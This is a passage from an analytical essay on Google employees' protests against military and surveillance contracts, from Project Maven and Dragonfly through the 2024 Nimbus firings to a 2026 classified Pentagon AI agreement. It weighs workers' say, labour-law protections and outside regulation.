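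The Beijing-born employee was worth listening to because his experience was unusual, so Knapp's argument about knowledge does not depend on the staff being typical. But if experience is what qualifies someone to be heard, a fair review of Maven would have needed to include former soldiers as well as privacy engineers, because a former soldier may know things about air strikes that a privacy engineer doesn't.

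### Leaving the work to others

Matt Zeiler, Clarifai's founder and chief executive, accepted that his company's technology would probably end up in autonomous weapons. He said countries like China were already doing this and the United States had to step up. He also thought the technology would save American soldiers and that greater accuracy would mean fewer civilian deaths. The target, he thought, would often be a weapons cache or a bridge with nobody near it. If he is right, engineers who keep good software from the army may make its strikes less accurate without reducing their number. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who had serious ethical concerns about Maven, agreed that computer vision could be more accurate than people.

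Thiel (2019), in *Good for Google, Bad for America*, called AI a military technology at its core and found it "shocking" that Google had started an AI lab in China while ending a contract with the Pentagon. Thiel had already accused Google of working with the Chinese military. Su (2019), in *The question of ‘patriotism’ in U.S.-China tech collaboration*, reports that US Treasury secretary Steven Mnuchin said he and President Trump had found no evidence of this.

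Thiel also had money at stake. His investment fund was the main backer of Anduril, the startup that reportedly took over Maven, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Peter Thiel missed out on China. Now he’s betting on American patriotism* (2019). His financial interest is a reason to be wary of him, but the takeover supports the claim that somebody else will do the work.

Others worried about losing influence. Smith, quoted in Axios' *Microsoft defends work with U.S. military* (2018), wrote that withdrawing would "reduce our opportunity to engage in the public debate" about using the technology responsibly. In *AI Ethics*, the bioethicist Moreno argues that the closer a use of their work comes to causing death or injury, the more reason engineers have to question it. But Moreno adds that if engineers stay away, someone else will design the safeguards, perhaps badly.

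Even if this would excuse an engineer for taking part, it is a weaker argument against giving workers a say than it seems, because workers with a say need not refuse everything. Moreno advises engineers to take "a seat at the table", and the August letter asks for one in the same words. Engineers can't insist on safeguards for a project their managers are hiding from them. Zeiler said he had briefed everyone on Clarifai's Maven team before they wrote any code, but one team member said many in the room were not entirely clear what the technology was for.

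The terms of a contract matter, as well as whether the company signs it. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner argues that Google can work with Western democracies and compete with China without giving in to every US government demand. Staff could, for example, press for a right to audit and still want the company to do the work.

Smith's point about influence looks weaker after 2026. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left Google DeepMind that October, told the BBC that Google seemed unable to control or veto how the Pentagon used its AI, and seemed to know little about those uses. Kirsch resigned over these concerns, so he is not a neutral witness. But a supplier that can't see how a customer uses its product will not have much influence over that customer.

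None of this fully answers Zeiler. If American engineers hold back and Chinese engineers don't, the United States may end up at a military disadvantage. Neither Zeiler nor his critics estimated how large that disadvantage would be.

### Management's right to decide

Bezos also said that senior leaders have to "make the right decision, even when it's unpopular", Packt Hub reported. Pichai was gentler in November 2018, the month of the walkout and the public Dragonfly letter. He saw many good things in giving employees a voice, but said, "There are decisions we make which they may not agree with", according to Maldonado (2019) in *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out*.

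A company with tens of thousands of employees can't hold a vote on every contract. Its customers need to know that it will finish what it starts. When a decision turns out badly, a specific person should be accountable for it. Knapp's complaint about splitting moral decisions into tiny pieces might apply equally to a system in which thousands of people share each decision.

The workers wanted a say in Google's decisions rather than control of the company. Marie Collins, an employee at the 2019 rally, wanted "a genuine voice" in decisions about working conditions and about products that affect users. Alphabet had 11 directors after the 2018 meeting, so an employee added to the board would have had one vote in 12. The founders would still have controlled the shareholder votes that elect directors.

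The more serious difficulty is that managers can ignore workers who have this kind of say. Google told the BBC in 2026 that it reviews its public-sector contracts through a consistent process, follows its AI principles, and has dedicated channels where staff can safely raise concerns. It had review procedures in 2018 too. Knapp said on the podcast that the company accepted criticism only if it did not challenge what management had already decided to do. Managers could easily treat an ethics panel with a few employees on it the same way.

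One solution would be to let the panel delay a project, or to make executives explain in writing why they overruled the panel. Management would still make the final decision, but it would be harder to pretend that nobody had objected.

### Knapp's turn to outside oversight

Knapp told Firewalls Don't Stop Dragons that at Google they had felt they were holding the company accountable, but that by 2024 they no longer believed change could come "solely from inside the system". They wanted independent oversight and routine safety testing. Knapp said that when you buy a teddy bear, somebody has made sure the material is fireproof, but nobody does anything like that for software.

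Knapp's model was aviation oversight. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, have their own technical experts and the authority to investigate. Knapp thinks technology companies should likewise have to explain their systems to experts they don't pay.

Google told its workers that rapid innovation was possible only if companies regulated themselves, and Knapp once believed this. Knapp now calls it a bluff, in which companies keep engineering details from regulators and then dismiss the regulators' rules as uninformed. By contrast, Knapp said that helping Google implement the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, was the only time they really saw what the company could do when it was highly motivated. This is one person's impression, but it carries some weight because Knapp had spent five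 years trying to improve Google from inside.

Others had reached similar conclusions earlier. Liz O'Sullivan, who resigned from Clarifai over Maven, said in 2019 that "The best way to impact change is through legislation and regulation". The organisers of the August 2018 letter had also said that employee protest could not be the only safeguard, although every remedy they proposed was internal to Google.

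Knapp now wants public institutions to set the rules for technology companies, which concedes a good deal to the critics. Smith also wanted to settle the ethics of military AI through such institutions. Regulators answer to the public in a way that the signatories of a petition don't. Regulation also helps with the worry about less careful firms, because it binds Google's domestic competitors as well as Google, though it wouldn't constrain China. Managers could decide as they liked within the rules.

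Knapp said change could not come "solely" from inside, but has not conceded that workers should stay out of these decisions. Outsiders can't inspect a project they have never heard of, and the public learned about Maven and Dragonfly because of leaks.

It is also unclear how well Knapp's proposal would work for armies. Knapp was talking mainly about software that companies sell or give to the public, and did not describe a regulator for military AI. An aviation regulator is independent of the airlines, but a federal regulator checking work for the Pentagon would belong to the same government as the customer, and much of what it would need to see is classified. Knapp warned in the same interview that governments are also "large power structures" that can hurt people just by collecting data. The inspectors would therefore have to be independent of the military as well as of Google, and Knapp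 did not say who they should be.

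## What did organising cost the workers, and did it change what Google built?

Until there are outside inspectors, the only check on a military or surveillance project is employees who are willing to object, and some Google employees lost their jobs after objecting. It is unclear what Knapp lost. Business Insider reported that Knapp cited burnout in their farewell post of September 2019 and also wrote that they "believe retaliation occurred", but gave no specifics about the retaliation. Google did not immediately comment.

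Knapp said on Firewalls Don't Stop Dragons in 2024 that, about a year before leaving Google, they had begun deliberately drawing the company's hostility towards themselves. They wanted to spare colleagues the brunt of it and to find the limits, so that others could decide knowingly whether to cross them. Knapp had also concluded that they could criticise Google more freely from outside. They said they were very proud of this.

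That year would have begun around September 2018, so it covers Knapp's signing of the Dragonfly letter and their appearance at the 2019 shareholder meeting. Knapp has not publicly described a demotion, a bad review or a lost project, so there is no specific act to check or for Google to rebut, though managers may well have been annoyed. The two accounts show that Knapp expected hostility and believes they encountered it, but not that Google punished Knapp or forced them out, since leaving was partly a tactical choice. If Google did retaliate, the fact that Knapp invited trouble would not excuse it, because people who organise usually invite trouble on purpose.

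### Two more detailed complaints

Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, who helped organise the walkout, were much more specific in an internal letter they posted that April, which ten colleagues also signed (Kowitt, 2019, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*). Stapleton, who had worked at Google for almost 12 years, wrote that two months after the walkout, managers told her she would be demoted, lose half the people who reported to her and drop a project they had already approved. After she complained to HR, she wrote, her manager ignored her, other people got her work, and the company told her to take medical leave although she wasn't ill. Google investigated and reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer.

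Whittaker's complaint concerned an outside council on AI ethics. Google had just disbanded the council after employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Whittaker wrote that the company then told her she could stay only if she gave up her work on AI ethics, including at the AI Now Institute, which she had co-founded.

Google said that it often reorganises teams and that "There has been no retaliation here". The timing does not disprove that, because large companies do move people around. Google's reversal of Stapleton's demotion after a lawyer called is better evidence for her side, since a company that had reorganised for ordinary business reasons would have less cause to back down. But Google could also have backed down to avoid a lawsuit. Both women left the company later that year.

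### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Lawyers call this protected concerted activity. Employers may not fire people for it, and the usual remedy if they do is reinstatement with back pay. The Act does not cover supervisors, so some of the managers who signed Google's petitions had less protection than their staff. It also does not protect employees in London or Dublin.

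The activity has to concern the workers' interests as employees. Pay, safety and harassment clearly qualify, so the walkout had a strong claim to protection. An objection to what a customer does with the product has a much weaker claim. In a 1953 case, technicians in a dispute with a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court held that the station could fire them because they had not connected their criticism to their working conditions. In 1978 the Court accepted that workers may campaign on wider political questions that affect them as employees, but said that at some point the connection becomes too weak for the law to protect them.

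An engineer who says "this drone contract will get people killed" may therefore have no legal protection, while one who says "you hid the purpose of my job from me" has a better argument. This encourages engineers to present moral objections as workplace grievances. It also makes the law least useful for the kind of protest that Knapp's view of responsibility seems to require.

Knapp learned about these rights because of James Damore, and their summary of his 2017 memo is unfair. They told the podcast that it expressed "the view that women should not work at Google", which Damore did not write. He argued that men and women differ on average in interests and temperament, partly for biological reasons, and that this might explain some of the gap in engineering and leadership. He acknowledged that the groups overlap heavily and that one can't infer anything about an individual from the averages.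 He also proposed ways to make the work more attractive to women, but opposed programmes restricted by sex or race. Many female colleagues still had reason to read the passage on women's supposedly higher neuroticism as a judgement on their fitness for the job.

Google fired Damore that August, and he complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the Act. In January 2018 one of the agency's lawyers advised that much of the memo was probably protected, but that its claims about biological differences were discriminatory enough to lose protection, and that Google had fired him only for those claims. Damore withdrew the complaint. His separate lawsuit ended in 2020 on undisclosed terms. Knapp relayed a theory, from people they would not name, that someone had constructed the memo as a legal test case. Knapp offered no evidence for it.

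Knapp also complained that Google's internal policies misled staff into thinking it was dangerous to talk to the press. A separate labour-board case gives this some support. Google settled it in September 2019, the month Knapp left, by agreeing to remind employees that they could discuss their working conditions, including with journalists.

### The dismissals of 2019 and 2024

In November 2019 Google fired four engineers, Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. Some of them had campaigned against selling cloud services to the US border agency. Google said they had broken data-security rules by searching for and sharing colleagues' documents and calendars. The four said they had been organising. The next month Google fired Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer who had written a browser pop-up that told colleagues about their labour rights when they visited the website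 of a consultancy known for opposing unions.

The board's prosecutors filed a complaint over Berland and Spiers in December 2020 and added the other three the next year, under new leadership. The parties settled confidentially, so no judge ruled on the case. The trial might have clarified whether opposing a government contract counts as protected activity.

The largest dismissals concerned Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have provided cloud computing to the Israeli government since 2021. Biddle (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the contract supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers. On 16 April 2024 employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of the head of its cloud business. Police arrested nine of them.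 Google fired 28 people the next day and about 20 more within a week. The company said it had confirmed that each person took part in the disruption, but the organisers said some had only been bystanders.

The dismissed workers went to the labour board too. Their case was difficult because their main objection was to a customer's conduct, and because the Supreme Court has held since 1939 that employers can fire workers for occupying the premises. Their best argument was that they had also protested about the treatment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues. There is no known ruling on their complaint. About 50 people lost their jobs, and Google kept the contract.

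### What changed, from 2018 to 2025

The organisers' clearest victory came in June 2018, when Google said it would not renew its Maven contract and published its AI Principles. The principles ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. They also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", but left Google to decide which norms counted.

The Principles had an effect within months. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with the Principles. It also said it lacked some of the required security certifications.

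Dragonfly took longer to end, and the petition probably gets too much credit for ending it. The Intercept reported in December 2018 that engineers had been using search records from a Chinese website Google owned to work out which results to censor, without telling the privacy team. After the privacy team confronted them, the engineers lost access to the data and the work largely stopped. By then the US vice president had also publicly called on Google to drop the project. A Google executive told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had terminated it. Employees mattered, but an important part of the pressure came from privacy reviewers doing their jobs, which is better evidence for Knapp's belief in that kind of work than for petitions.

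On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner's account of his resignation, Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed. Google now weighs benefits against risks case by case. Turner objects that a principle should be a commitment made in advance, so that nobody can talk themselves out of it later. I think the workers lost that kind of commitment, because they could hold management to a published ban far more easily than to a private judgement about benefits.

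Google still refuses some work. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, but dropped out on 11 February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* notes that the official reason was a lack of "resourcing". There is no evidence that staff pressure caused this decision. OpenAI, xAI and Palantir had also advanced, so the Pentagon had other suppliers.

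### Maven without Google

Maven continued. Anduril took on some of the work, and Palantir came to run the main system under a contract whose ceiling had risen to about $1.3 billion by 2025. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the military used the system to help hit over 1,000 targets in a day, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials quoted in the press attributed the strike to old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

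This is strong evidence for the replaceability objection, because the Pentagon got a far more capable targeting system even after Google's engineers refused. The refusal worked for an employee who wanted to avoid taking part, but not for one who wanted to keep AI out of targeting. Nobody can know whether it delayed the system by months or years, or whether Google would have built a more careful one. Even if investigators eventually blame the software for the school strike, that won't show that Google's version would have been more careful.

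### The classified agreement of April 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. Turner tried to stop Google from agreeing. He thought executives had learned to withstand sit-ins and mass petitions, and that a few people who were very hard to replace would have more influence. So he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition to Dean. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body, and sent it to Hassabis, who referred it to policy staff. Turner says the staff never gave him an assessment.

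Dean did sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic, a rival AI company that had refused the Pentagon's terms. The New York Times reported in March, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned a military contract in 2018, and that the brief added to their concerns. So the Maven protest still affected Google's reputation as a supplier eight years later, although it did not prevent the deal.

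More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Sundar Pichai a letter on 27 April, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They asked him to refuse all classified work because harmful uses on secret networks "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They also wanted Google to disclose its defence contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees, Quartz (2026) reported. The August 2018 letter made a very similar demand for an ethics board, which suggests that little came of it.

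In the 2026 letter, unlike the Dragonfly letter, the signatories said they themselves had a responsibility. They wrote that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most unethical uses, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*. There is no sign that Knapp was involved in the letter, but its position is very close to the view Knapp's own statements imply.

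Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement, which amended an existing contract, says the technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but experts say this does not bind the Pentagon, the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan writes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told her that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that got in the way of a lawful use. Google said it was proud to support national security as part of a "broad consortium" of companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

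*‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts, calling the decision "unavoidable". Turner published his account in July. Dean left in August, but Turner acknowledges that no public information connects this to the deal. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the agreement. She resigned in October over the company's American and Israeli contracts, Biddle reports. Andreas Kirsch left the same month. None of these departures is known to have changed the agreement.

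By November the argument had moved on to whether DeepMind's staff could talk about their work. To get the job, many had signed a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, even after leaving. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and one said its purpose was "to basically intimidate people", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Google said it did not plan to enforce the clause against former staff. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google has begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones.

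If Google doesn't intend to enforce the promise, it could release existing staff from it in writing. British law voids contract terms that prevent whistleblowing, but that protection covers specific kinds of wrongdoing and danger, not every criticism an engineer might make. An employee who can't afford a lawyer may keep quiet.

### Why the staff had less influence

Fewer people protested in 2026. Beatrice Nolan reports that the letter had around a thousand signatures by early May, or roughly half a per cent of Alphabet's about 190,000 employees. The Maven letter had drawn over 4,000 from a much smaller workforce, roughly ten times the share. But this leaves open why so few signed in 2026.

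Layoffs may have worsened the decline in workers' influence, but they can't have started it. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that job cuts had weakened workers' position and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. People who fear for their jobs will think harder about signing a letter. But Google's first mass layoffs came in January 2023, and staff had already failed to stop Nimbus in 2021, when engineers could find new jobs easily.

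Harsher discipline fits the dates better, because the first dismissals came in 2019. Laura Nolan also said that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some colleagues had not heard of the 2026 letter, and that Google had never clearly announced the negotiations. The Maven organisers had months to collect names before a renewal decision, but the 2026 letter reached Pichai on the day of the signing.

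Politics had also changed. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products, a decision Anthropic challenged in court. In 2018 Google had mainly risked losing business and being called unpatriotic. Its executives could now also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already agreed. But fear of the government is at most a partial explanation, because Google loosened its Principles a year before the dispute and left the drone contest without any reported punishment.

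Direct revenue explains the deal least. The classified agreement amended a contract worth $200 million, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about $400 billion, so the whole contract was worth about 0.05 per cent of that. In 2018, Google had passed up a chance at fifty times as much money. Executives may care more about future contracts or about staying on good terms with Washington, but then the motive is partly political.

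The product matters too, and I suspect it gets too little attention. In 2018 Google needed its engineers to build new things for the Pentagon. Nine of them refused to work on the air-gapped system that Laura Nolan had objected to, which reportedly delayed Google's pursuit of secret contracts. By 2026 Google had an air-gapped cloud and a general-purpose model that it was already selling to other customers. Engineers could still resign, but they had already done the work the Pentagon was buying.
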